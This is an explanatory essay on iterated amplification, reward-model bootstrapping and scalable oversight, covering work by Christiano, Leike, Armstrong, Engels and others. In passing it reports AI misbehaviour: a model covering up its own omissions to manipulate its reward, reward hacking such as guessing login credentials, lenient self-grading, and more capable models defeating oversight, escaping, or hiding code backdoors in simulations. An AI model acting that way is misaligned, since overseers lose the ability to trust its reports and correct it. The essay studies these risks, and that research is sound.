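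This worked without any human-written problems. A coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. However, an interpreter can check only the model's answer, not its aims in giving it. A version based on a Llama model occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning and called an "uh-oh moment".

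A system can also improve on a problem without having its answers to that problem checked. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) gave a model one hard programming problem at a time. The model wrote related practice problems, each with a reference program, and trained on those. An interpreter ran the reference programs to get correct outputs for the practice problems, but training never used a check on the original problem. On a set of hard problems, the average share of correct answers still rose by 35 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the model initially had almost no chance of solving the original problem. Yoshiyama and colleagues note that other self-play systems use proof checkers, programs that verify mathematical proofs, instead of an interpreter.

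### Language models without an outside check

A common substitute for an outside check is a vote. The model answers the same question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. This can help. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority of 15 attempts will be right about 79% of the time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that voting will remain useful as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 21% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that rewarding the majority answer drives a model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong.

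R-Zero, an ungrounded system, trains a problem writer and a solver against each other and relies on votes to choose the answers. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of those voted answers fell from 79% to 63%. In VisPlay, a similar system for images, it fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example that closely resembles the faulty permutation rule. After training on science questions with majority-vote rewards, a small model gave 0 as its final answer to questions about a sugar solution and a spinning wheel, even though its written working had reached the correct answer both times. It received the full reward of 1.0 because all its attempts agreed on 0.

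*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of the loop needs the outside check. A model wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. Before training, its accuracy was about 0.14. The researchers varied whether the rewards used the interpreter's output or only the model's own answers. They also varied whether the interpreter filtered the problems, admitting only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

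| Source of the rewards | Interpreter filters the problems? | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter's output | Yes | 0.71 |
| Model's own answers | Yes | 0.67 |
| Interpreter's output | No | 0.002 |
| Model's own answers | No | 0.007 |

The second row is encouraging for methods without an external objective. The model learned nearly as well from agreement among its own answers as from the correct answers, as long as an external filter removed badly posed problems. Without the filter, the pool filled with programs whose output was ambiguous, and agreement on those is easy to reach and means little. It is unclear what could filter questions about values, since no program can test whether such a question has a definite answer.

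The failure was also hard to anticipate. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that the filter would have rejected, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the test problems hardly changed. When they let through 40%, test accuracy fell to 0.004. The wider gap was an early warning, but they could measure it only because they had the correct answers.

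Other results are more encouraging. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds, though the method began with some human-labelled data. As of October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) called it an open question when training without labels works.

Voting doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as writing or giving advice, where good answers can differ. For these tasks, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model, the Judge, alongside a problem writer and a solver. Some of the Judge's training was based directly on amplification. The problem writer split a task into parts, the solver answered each part, and the problem writer combined the results. The Judge then learned to prefer the combined answer to one the solver wrote in a single attempt. Other training pairs taught it to prefer the solver's answers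 to the problem writer's.

J-Zero improved through all ten rounds of training, while R-Zero and another competing method peaked after two. J-Zero's average score on three open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 20.8 with a 4-billion-parameter solver. With a fixed Judge, it reached only 16.4.

At first, however, the combined answers were usually worse. Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the training, preferred them in only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round. They began to win more than half in the fourth round and later won 70 to 80%, once the solver could answer the parts reliably. The early mistakes did not ruin the Judge. Even when Chu and colleagues removed the other kind of training pair, the final score across all benchmarks fell by only about one point. This is some evidence that later rounds can correct earlier errors without an external objective. But the Judge started as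 a ready-made reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the solver it was judging, so it did not have to learn good judgement from nothing.

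## Is a reward model being bootstrapped?

J-Zero's Judge was a reward model that kept learning alongside the model it scored. Whether iterated amplification contains such a reward model depends on how the new model is trained. If the new model imitates the team, there is no reward model to bootstrap. If the team's judgements train a reward model, each round's reward comes indirectly from the previous round's model, which advises the person whose judgements set the reward.

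### Where the goal is kept

Under imitation, no part of the system scores a transit design as good or bad. The goal is implicit in how the planner combines the replies. Suppose she learns from one copy of X, the model in training, that the first design would cost $200 million less, and from another that its trains would run late twice as often. If she recommends the second design, her choice reflects how much she thinks punctuality is worth. X picks up that trade-off along with the facts, without anyone having to write it down. Christiano and colleagues contrasted this with specifying a reward function and then training a capable agent to maximise it.

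With a reward model, each round has four steps:

1. The planner compares pairs of reports with help from copies of the current model, and picks the better report in each pair.
2. A reward model learns to predict her choices.
3. A new model learns to write reports that get high scores.
4. Copies of the new model replace the old ones as her helpers.

The developers can discard the reward model after step 3, because the next one learns from fresh comparisons by a planner with better help. The judge is what improves from round to round, and each reward model copies the judge at one moment and takes fewer resources to use. Training a stronger reward model directly on a weaker one's labels is a different procedure, in which no person provides the comparisons.

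### Why reward learning alone produces weaker agents

In March 2017, Christiano described how reward learning and amplification could work together to train *benign* agents, his term for agents that don't optimise for anything their user would object to, even when they make mistakes. The plan was for *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what to do from rewards without building an explicit model of the world to plan with.

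The plan starts with a slow, benign overseer, H. Reward learning turns H's judgements into a reward function, which is used to train a fast agent, A. The training also has to be *robust*, meaning that A stays benign, though not necessarily competent, in situations unlike the ones it trained on. For example, an agent trained on bus and rail networks may give useless advice about ferries, as long as it does not start working towards something the planner would object to.

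Reward learning gains speed but loses capability, because A acquires roughly only those of H's abilities that the learning algorithm can pick up. If the planner can assess costs, timetables and the mood of a public meeting, but the algorithm can learn to assess only costs and timetables, A will be able to assess only those two. If A then oversaw the training of another agent in the same way, the new agent could be expected to match A at best, and in practice it would probably lose some ability too. If each generation kept 90% of the abilities of the one before, only about 35% would be left after ten generations.

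Amplification goes the other way. H might get an hour to make a decision and consult A thousands of times during that hour. Christiano calls this combination Hᴬ. It costs thousands of times as much to run as A, but it should make better decisions. It also has to stay benign, so the group must not acquire preferences of its own as it becomes more capable. The two operations alternate:

H → A → Hᴬ → A⁺ → Hᴬ⁺ → …

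Each arrow to a version of A represents a round of reward learning, and each arrow to a version of H represents a round of amplification.

Christiano argued by induction that every agent in the sequence would be benign if both operations preserved that property. To reach the best performance that reinforcement learning can achieve, amplification must also never get stuck. For every level of capability short of the maximum, some agent below that level must form a team above it. A more capable agent must also form a team at least as capable as a weaker agent's team. Christiano had not formalised either argument and was unsure whether they could be completely formalised.

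One commenter doubted that amplification was necessary, because an exact imitation of a decent person would be as well aligned as that person, and a decent person's moral reasoning might be good enough. The reply was that the hard part of judging what is good lies in understanding the situation, including whether people actually have adequate control of it, rather than in moral reasoning. A planner with excellent values can still approve a bad design if she doesn't notice that it leaves out the cost of maintenance.

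### One model that helps set its own reward

A sequence of separate agents is the easiest version to analyse, but it may waste a lot of computation. It was also so far from how people trained models that Christiano would have been surprised to see it work. The alternative is to collapse the sequence into a single agent that learns from a reward function and also helps the overseer define it. One can picture each moment's agent overseeing its successor, which starts as a copy.

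The collapsed version creates a new danger. Suppose A writes reports on transit designs, and the planner consults A when she scores the reports out of ten. A sound report deserves a 6. One that leaves out the maintenance costs deserves a 4, but it looks like a 9 to the planner if A assures her that nothing is missing.

| A's advice to the planner | Score for a sound report | Score for a misleading report |
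|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 4 |
| Covers up omissions | 6 | 9 |

While the advice is honest, sound reports score higher, so training makes them more common. Once the advice covers up omissions, training favors misleading reports because they now score higher. The planner also relies on A to judge A's own advice, so bad advice can earn credit too. Either pattern can sustain itself, but the bad one produces higher scores. Christiano describes the bad pattern as an unattractive equilibrium in which A manipulates the reward function, which then rewards manipulation. A could start this process without planning to deceive anybody, simply by habitually overlooking its own omissions.

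Christiano offers two remedies. One is for H to make some judgements without relying on A. In the example, the planner could check a random sample of reports herself and give each misleading one its correct score of 4. She would have to check more than 60% of them before misleading reports lost their advantage. If she instead gave a 0 whenever she found an omission, checking just over a third would be enough. But this works only for reports she can judge alone, and the scheme exists because she can't judge many of them without help.

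The other remedy is to have her consult an older version of A, a method researchers also use to stabilise self-play. An older version has not learned to conceal the current model's latest habits. But it may still share earlier habits, and it is probably worse at spotting subtle omissions. Christiano notes that both remedies implicitly bring back the sequence of separate agents, though perhaps using fewer resources.

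Collapsing the sequence into a single agent also makes it harder to control the pace of training. If reward learning is safe only when the agent improves slowly, developers training a sequence of agents can limit how much each one improves on the last. They have no obvious way to set a similar limit for a single agent that keeps learning.

A policy can affect its own reward even when it does none of the judging. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that a policy's outputs can bias the preference data used to train its reward model.

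### What the overseer would cost

Christiano also estimated how much all this might add to the cost of training:

overhead = t + f × c

Here t is the extra training that reward learning and robustness require, f is the number of calls to the overseer for each call to the agent, and c is how many times more a call to the overseer costs. Christiano would have been happy with 10%, 0.01% and 1,000:

10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 10% + 10% = 20%

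With these numbers, the agent acts 10,000 times for every judgement by the team, and each judgement uses as many resources as 1,000 actions. A training run with a million actions would need 100 judgements, or 100 hours of work if the person spent an hour on each.

The result is very sensitive to f. Raters in the 2017 experiments saw less than 1% of what the policy did, but even at an f of 1%, an overseer that costs 1,000 times as much as the agent would add an overhead of 1,010%, so training would cost about 11 times as much as it would without the scheme. If the team had to judge every action, training would cost about 1,000 times as much.

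The reward model makes the lower figures possible. It learns from the one action in 10,000 that the team judges, and it scores the other 9,999, much as H′ stood in for the expert in the 2018 algorithm. Consulting the team less often reduces the resources needed for training but leaves more of the scoring to the reward model, which brings back the risk of reward hacking.

Training a sequence of ten agents would take ten times as long as training one, if each took equally long. Developers could avoid this by using the collapsed version or by reusing work from earlier agents. The earlier agents might also take much less time to train. If each took only 20% as long as the next, the earlier agents together would add 20% + 4% + 0.8% + …, or 25%, to the time needed to train the last one.

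Christiano thought there was a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%, that the basic strategy could eventually train benign agents that matched the best model-free ones. The largest technical doubt was whether training could be robust enough to rule out malign behaviour. The strategy also left out systems that do a lot of explicit planning, which Christiano expected to be an obstacle.

### Assistants for a human judge

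*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar scheme, *recursive reward modelling*. A person trains a first agent, A₁, with an ordinary reward model. A₁ then helps the person evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, which later helps to evaluate a third. An assisting agent might summarise a large amount of data, supply background information or solve a subproblem that the person has split off. The person still gives the feedback, and a reward model still learns from it.

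Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to produce one reward would be slow and expensive. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. Most educated people could do them, so they could also judge whether an assistant has done them well.

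The scheme relies on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues point out that this fails for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question. Similarly, a one-word recommendation between two transit designs gives the planner almost nothing to check. Evaluation should usually be easier again if the agent has to explain its answer.

They use an analogy from complexity theory to suggest which problems the method might handle. An ordinary reward model suits problems of the form "find an *x* that passes this test". Adding one assistant extends this to "find an *x* that passes this test for every *y*". For example, A₂ could propose a transit design, *x*, and A₁ could look for the most damaging objection, *y*. The planner would have to judge only one design and one objection at a time. Each further assistant could add another layer. The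 analogy describes what perfectly trained agents could do, but it does not show that training will produce them.

The person also has to split the evaluation into parts that leave nothing out. If nobody assesses the novel's dialogue, the next agent may write it in whatever way raises its other scores. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to propose a list of things to check and another to point out what is missing.

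Leike and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of supervised learning or imitation. One difference is that the helpers in Christiano's scheme are copies of one general agent, while in recursive reward modelling each assistant must have a simpler and narrower task than the agent it helps to evaluate. But they also suggest that the agents could share parameters or even be copies of one another. That would save computation but risk the same bad equilibrium as in Christiano's collapsed version.

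A separate reward model also makes faults easier to locate. If an agent behaves badly, developers can check whether the reward model scored the wrong thing or the policy failed to learn from good scores. Under imitation, the goal and the behaviour are in the same network, so there is no separate reward to examine. With either approach, errors might build up from one agent to the next, which Leike and colleagues left as an important open question. As the sequence of agents gets longer, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and has less chance of catching these errors.

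### AI feedback in current training

The closest common practice to bootstrapping a reward model is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the best-known form, *constitutional AI*. People write a set of principles called a constitution. A second model uses those principles to judge pairs of answers, and its preferences become a score for training the first model. Models trained on AI feedback have been more harmless than models trained on human feedback alone. They also hallucinate less and do better on some reasoning tasks.

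Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used constitutional AI since 2023. Its first constitution was a list of standalone principles. The version it published in January 2026 is a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic says Claude uses this document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can help train future versions. This resembles Christiano's sequence of separate agents, with one version helping to train the next.

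Claude models contributed to the constitution itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude for feedback on it. People led the writing and can reject anything the models suggest, but earlier models have still helped to shape the standard for later ones, as well as to apply it.

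Developers also still use human judgements. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that choosing between responses is one of the jobs it gives to crowd workers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. That figure counts all exchanges, so it does not show how many comparisons were used to train a reward model.

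Two Chinese laboratories have come closer to the collapsed version. Moonshot AI's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model that ranks its own answers to open-ended requests, such as creative writing. The model compares the answers in pairs against *rubrics*, or written lists of criteria. Some rubrics set out general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and people write others for particular kinds of task. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model learns how to judge answers from existing preference data.

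During training, Moonshot keeps updating the model's judgement using tasks with checkable answers, in the hope that learning to recognise correct solutions will also make it better at recognising good essays. The checkable answers are a partial substitute for the finished games in AlphaGo Zero. They can correct a judge that is bad at arithmetic, but it is less clear that they would correct one that prefers flattering essays.

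Checkable tasks can also reward the wrong thing. Anthropic found that some of the computer-use tasks in Mythos 5.1's training had accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in tasks outside the training set.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges the two roles further by using one network both to write answers and to act as the reward model on tasks that are hard to check. The network reasons about an answer before scoring it, and reinforcement learning trains both its writing and its judging. DeepSeek reports that this approach performs very well with only a small, diverse set of human annotations, whereas conventional reward models need extensive annotation.

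DeepSeek also uses distillation on a large scale. It trains more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single student to match their predictions on text the student has written. But the specialists teach the student separately and do not work together on questions that none of them could answer alone.

Some researchers have trained the judging role on consistency. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one model both writes research reports and chooses the rubrics for scoring them. It earns extra reward for choosing rubrics that produce stable, reproducible results. This can help remove vague criteria, but it does not ensure that the remaining ones are useful. A rubric that checked only for headings would be very consistent. The faulty permutation rule had the same weakness, since the model and the team agreed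 perfectly on wrong answers.

A model that judges its own work may also grade it too leniently. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first Claude model to do so since Opus 4.7. A policy under training will exploit even small errors if they are consistent.

These methods share an important part of Christiano's proposal. A model's judgements train that model or its successor, and people supply the starting point through principles, rubrics and example comparisons. The published descriptions don't include his proposed team of a person and many copies of a model. In current practice, a model usually reads and scores an answer without a person taking part.

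Rubrics do split a judgement into parts, and can make it easier for people to see and change what a model is learning to value. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns Claude's constitution into separately scored criteria and uses AI feedback to set their initial weights. Developers can then adjust each weight separately. For example, they can penalise excessively harsh feedback more heavily without changing the penalty for excessively soft feedback. But a weighted list is much simpler than a planner's investigation. If a report leaves out the maintenance bill and no criterion covers maintenance, the scores may not reveal the omission.

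Current methods also don't ensure that the judge is more capable than the model it judges. In DeepSeek's case, the two are the same network. The judge may still have an advantage, because judging is often easier than writing and the judge can use more computation for reasoning. This is a weak form of amplification, similar to Deep Cogito's. It could improve a model's essays, but we have less reason to expect it to expose a flaw that the same model could not detect while writing.

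| Version | Who supplies the judgement | Is there a reward model? | What grounds the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A person with copies of the model | No | How the person splits questions and combines replies |
| Christiano's sequence of agents | A person with copies of the previous agent | Yes, a new one each round | The person's judgement, if the helpers are benign |
| Christiano's collapsed version | A person with copies of the agent in training | Yes, and it changes throughout training | Judgements the person makes alone or with an older copy |
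| Recursive reward modelling | A person with assistants trained on narrower tasks | Yes, for each agent | The person's direct feedback on the simplest tasks |
| Constitutional AI | A model that applies written principles | Yes, based on the model's preferences | The constitution, alongside crowd workers' choices at Anthropic |
| *Kimi K2* | The model itself | The model fills the role | Rubrics, preference data and tasks with checkable answers |
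| *DeepSeek-V4* | The model itself | The model fills the role | Rubrics and a small set of human annotations |

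## What does the argument for alignment guarantee?

Every version of the scheme in which a person supplies the judgement depends on the same argument by induction. It has four premises:

1. The first overseer is benign.
2. When a model is benign, the team that a person forms with copies of it is also benign.
3. When a team is benign, the model trained on its answers or judgements is also benign.
4. Small chances of failure do not build up into a large one over many rounds.

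If all four are true, every model in the sequence is benign, however capable it becomes.

The argument needs premise 4 because Christiano expected the other premises to hold only with high probability. He warned in 2017 that the chance of an error might grow exponentially from round to round. He had not formalised the argument for alignment or the one about capability.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the premises do. The conclusion follows from them by ordinary induction, so all the difficulty lies in showing that they are true. Reducing the problem to these premises is still useful, because researchers can study one round at a time, starting with models weak enough for people to check. However, premises 2 and 3 must hold at every level of capability, and experiments can test them only at levels that models have already reached.

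The conclusion is also only about a model's aims, so a benign model may still make serious mistakes. A model is benign only relative to a particular user. If the planner owns land along one of the routes, premise 1 is false from the city's point of view, and every later model learns from her judgement.

### How failures add up

Suppose each round has a 1% chance of producing a model that isn't benign, and no later round repairs the damage. The chance of failure within 20 rounds is then 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

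This assumes that the risk stays at 1% per round, but teams can make it grow. Suppose the planner consults ten copies of a model, each copy fails with probability ε, and any one failure spoils the team's answer. The team then fails with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^10 ≈ 10ε

when ε is small. If ε is 1%, the team fails 9.6% of the time. A new model that copies this team faithfully also fails 9.6% of the time, so a team with ten copies of the new model fails 63% of the time. After a third round, failure is almost certain.

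A better first model only delays the rise in the failure rate. If the first model fails once in a million times, the failure rate reaches 63% after six rounds. If it fails once in a billion times, reaching that rate takes nine rounds.

The assumption that any failure spoils the answer is pessimistic, since the planner may notice a bad reply and ignore it. But with ten calls, she would have to catch nine out of ten bad replies to keep the failure rate from growing.

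### Voting among copies

In October 2016 Christiano proposed *reliability amplification*, which combines several copies of a model into a group that fails less often than any one copy. Three copies discuss a question, and each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random from those with the most approvals. If two copies are malign, the group will probably fail, but this should be rare. The method is meant for the more common case of one malign copy and two benign ones, where it helps if the benign copies can recognise a good proposal, or each other, more often than chance.

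In the best case, the two benign copies always prevail. The group then fails only when at least two of the three copies fail, which has probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε²

A vote fails with a probability of about 3ε², which is about 0.03% when ε is 1%. If the planner replaces each of her ten calls with a vote, her team fails with a probability of about 10 × 3ε², or 30ε². This is less than ε only if ε is below about 1/30, or 3.3%.

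| Round | One copy per call, starting at 1% | Majority of three, starting at 1% | Majority of three, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.03% | 13% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 0.0002% | 39% |

Below the threshold, each round is safer than the last. Above it, voting only slows the decline.

These figures assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each copy's failures have a cause that makes all three fail together. Each vote then fails with probability at least ε/10, and a team that relies on ten votes fails with probability about ε. The team is therefore no more reliable than a single copy, however small ε is. If the copies share more than a tenth of their failures, the failure rate grows.

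Copies of one model are likely to share many failures. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates redundancy with three copies of a language model that separately assess a patient's symptoms and then vote on the diagnosis. Voting would remove errors that vary from one copy to the next, but not a mistake that all three had learned from the same medical texts.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and hopes that a group of his copies would want this only one day in a billion. With three fully independent copies and majority voting, the rate would be about three days in a trillion. But if the copies shared one in a thousand of these lapses, the group could do no better than one day in a billion.

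He then discusses situations that cause failure, a problem he calls *security amplification*. Voting makes failure more likely when each copy is already more likely to fail than not, as with training on majority answers.

Even if the copies fail independently, the benign ones have to agree on which answers are good. Computers that guard against faults by repeating a calculation can check that the results match, but two careful planners may propose different good designs. Christiano considers a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

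The copies also need similar abilities, since a much cleverer malign copy could propose a plan whose flaw the others can't see. Arguing and voting take time that the copies could otherwise spend on the question.

Capability amplification and reliability amplification therefore each undo some of the other's gains. Suppose each round of capability amplification makes failures ten times as common, and each round of voting makes them a hundred times rarer. One round of voting then offsets two rounds of capability amplification, and the scheme makes progress if the voting removes less capability than those two rounds add. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that the real numbers would allow such progress. If they didn't, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to the attempt to build a powerful aligned agent from weak ones.

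Training on approval gives some protection against the overseer's occasional mistakes, even without voting. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the overseer gives a random 1% of bad reports a perfect score. This raises the average score of bad reports by at most 0.01, so the model still learns to avoid writing them. A model trained by imitation would instead learn to make the same mistakes 1% of the time. Neither method corrects a mistake that the overseer makes every time.

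### Nice only because it is weak

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that "preserving alignment" was a valid idea. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he argued that alignment almost always depends on what a system can do and what people ask of it. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence which messages people send. An AI that only answers questions may be safe as long as it stays contained.

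Armstrong writes T[n] for the tasks that the nth model attempts and P[n] for the policies it can choose among. He accepts that some process could probably ensure that the next model is aligned on T[n] with P[n]. But the next model will attempt more tasks and have more policies to choose among, so the scheme requires it to be aligned on T[n+1] with P[n+1]. Armstrong considers this a completely different and much harder question.

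In a later post he said more simply that a model may be "nice" only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain policies. One commenter suggested an AI with no aims about its energy use, which starts at one watt and grows tenfold each round. For several rounds nobody would notice a problem, and every check would find the models harmless. After ten rounds the AI would be using 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

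Christiano replied with a stronger definition, under which an aligned model takes no unaligned actions and judges its successor's decisions in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to preserve it in turn. Armstrong agreed that this property carries over from one model to the next, as the induction requires. But he found it far less intuitive than niceness, because people would have to ensure that the first model had it. They would need to know how that model would judge models more capable than itself, and testing its current behavior would not be enough to establish this.

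Armstrong expected any definition of alignment to fall into one of four cases. It might not carry over from one round to the next. It might carry over but leave out too much. It might already contain a complete account of human values, which would make the induction pointless. Or it might work, but only one or two rounds would be needed. He thought the last case was the least likely.

The main alternative to a complete account of human values is *corrigibility*, a disposition to help people stay in control and to notice and correct mistakes. Wei Dai explained in a comment on Armstrong's first post that Christiano hopes to preserve corrigibility. For example, a planner's assistant doesn't need to know exactly how much the city values punctuality if it asks when unsure and doesn't manipulate the answer. The hope is that small errors in learning corrigibility will do less harm than small errors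 in learning values, since a corrigible model would help people find them. Dai added that this "may well be a mirage", and that corrigibility might be as hard to learn as values.

Armstrong also worried that whatever people check for will become a target. Suppose the planner runs many copies at once and stops as soon as one produces a plan she likes. The next model learns to quickly produce plans she likes, and after several more rounds the models may be experts in manipulating her. He was more hopeful about using only a few rounds. For example, a team built from the tenth model might be better than any person at working out how to specify human preferences, and could help people design a safe system by other means.

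### Small gaps between models

Christiano's inductive argument relies on keeping the gap between overseer and student small. In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, he agreed that people would be doomed if they had to deal with an arbitrarily powerful system whose aims they didn't know. But he argued that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they could build one with an IQ of 199. The goal was to "maintain alignment as an inductive invariant", so that each round passes it on, instead of suddenly adding alignment to a very powerful system.

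Buck Shlegeris, who later co-authored the 2018 paper, guessed Yudkowsky would answer that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would certainly help, but people are unlikely to have one. In this guess, even the first, unimpressive model in the sequence would need a learning algorithm so powerful that it might produce a system with aims of its own. A long sequence of careful imitations would also probably be too slow to compete with someone who built the final system directly.

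Christiano replied that the first model would be a subhuman AI much like those that already existed, so critics who thought the scheme would fail at the first step should be able to name something that couldn't be done with existing systems. Yudkowsky, as Shlegeris presented him, did so by predicting that the neural networks of 2017 would not be much help in amplification.

That prediction mostly doesn't apply to today's language models, which can split tasks and combine the results, as they did in J-Zero. The worry about hidden aims is a reason to doubt premise 3, and making models more capable doesn't remove it.

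Small gaps also add risk, because they require more rounds. If each round preserves alignment with probability 99.9%, the chance of failure is 2% over 20 rounds but 63% over 1,000.

### When do several small steps beat one large one?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, a trusted model, and a *Houdini*, a more capable model that tries to defeat the oversight. Each player has an Elo rating for the game, G for the Guard and H for the Houdini, and the Guard wins with probability

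p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

A player's rating in a particular game depends on its general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that the rating is constant for models too weak to play, rises linearly with general ability, and is constant again once models play as well as the game allows. General ability has its own Elo scale, based on people's votes in a public comparison of chatbots.

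When a Guard defeats a slightly more capable Houdini, that Houdini becomes the trusted Guard for the next step. The process succeeds only if the Guard wins every time, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and that every point of general ability adds one point to either player's game rating. With n equal steps, each Houdini is 800/n points more capable than its Guard. The Guard may also have a head start, *a*, which is the number of points by which it would outrate a Houdini of equal general ability. The chance of success is then

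(1 / (1 + 10^((800/n − a)/400)))^n

| Number of steps | No head start | Head start of 400 | Head start of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 9% | 78% |

One large step is the least bad option when there is no head start. A head start makes several smaller steps better, until the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Engels and colleagues proved that for a very large head start, the best number of steps approaches the total gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points. In this example, that is four or five steps.

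They then estimated the head starts and slopes from four games played by language models, and calculated the chance of success for a gap of 400 points with the best number of steps. It was 51.7% for judging a debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a backdoor hidden in code, and 9.4% for preventing an AI's escape in a simulation. A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the debate figure is close to chance. The chances generally fell further as the gap grew.

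These are not estimates for iterated amplification. Engels and colleagues instructed the Houdinis to act as adversaries, whereas in Christiano's scheme the new model learns from a benign team and, if premise 3 holds, never becomes an opponent. Christiano's overseer is also a whole team, which should be more capable than a single Guard. On the other hand, the model used by Engels and colleagues is generous in assuming that a Houdini becomes completely trustworthy after the Guard wins once. In that model, amplification is an attempt to give the overseer a larger head start, because without one, dividing the gap into smaller steps makes failure more likely.

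### Theorems about perfect training

Some results about the scheme have proofs, but they concern correct answers rather than benign aims. Many are about *debate*, a related method proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In debate, two models argue about a question, a person picks the winner, and each model learns to win. Christiano has written that he and Irving consider debate and iterated amplification nearly equivalent, in that probably either both will work or neither will.

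Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes there are below one million. The answer is 78,498, but Alice claims 78,500. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If she gives the true figure of 41,538, she is committed to a false figure for the upper half. Bob points to that half, Alice has to divide it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If Bob is a strong debater, he can therefore expose a false total to a judge who does little more than add.

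Irving and colleagues used this kind of argument to relate debate to *complexity classes*, which group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with problem size. They modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With perfect play, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They called the results "analogies only" and did not expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE.

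Hubinger extended the approach to amplification in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) and a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. The table gives the largest complexity class each method is known to reach with perfect training.

| Method | Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating one person | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory |
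| Imitative amplification, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Imitative amplification with pointers (strong HCH) | R | Solvable by any program that always finishes |

In the proof for amplification, the person helps to simulate a computer one step at a time. She finds out what the computer does at step one billion by asking the model about the previous step and the contents of nearby memory, then applying a single rule. Her own work is simple, and the step number is short enough to write down. The model works out the previous step the same way, and so on back to the start. The proof depends on a model that never makes mistakes, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of an error at each of a billion steps would make the whole calculation go wrong more often than not.

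Hubinger assumes that the person can reliably solve any problem in P, that training produces an optimal model, and that the person can consult that model during training. If all three hold, the answers are correct, though the person may have no way to check them.

A commenter objected that no physical machine could behave as the proofs require. If P and PSPACE are different, as is usually assumed, a machine that can solve only problems in P can't reach the optimum, so an argument that the optimum is safe wouldn't apply to any model people could build. Another commenter replied that knowing a training method's target is still useful, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if it provably converges under ideal conditions. The second commenter also doubted that P describes a person well, since multiplying a trillion numbers is in P but nobody could do it by hand.

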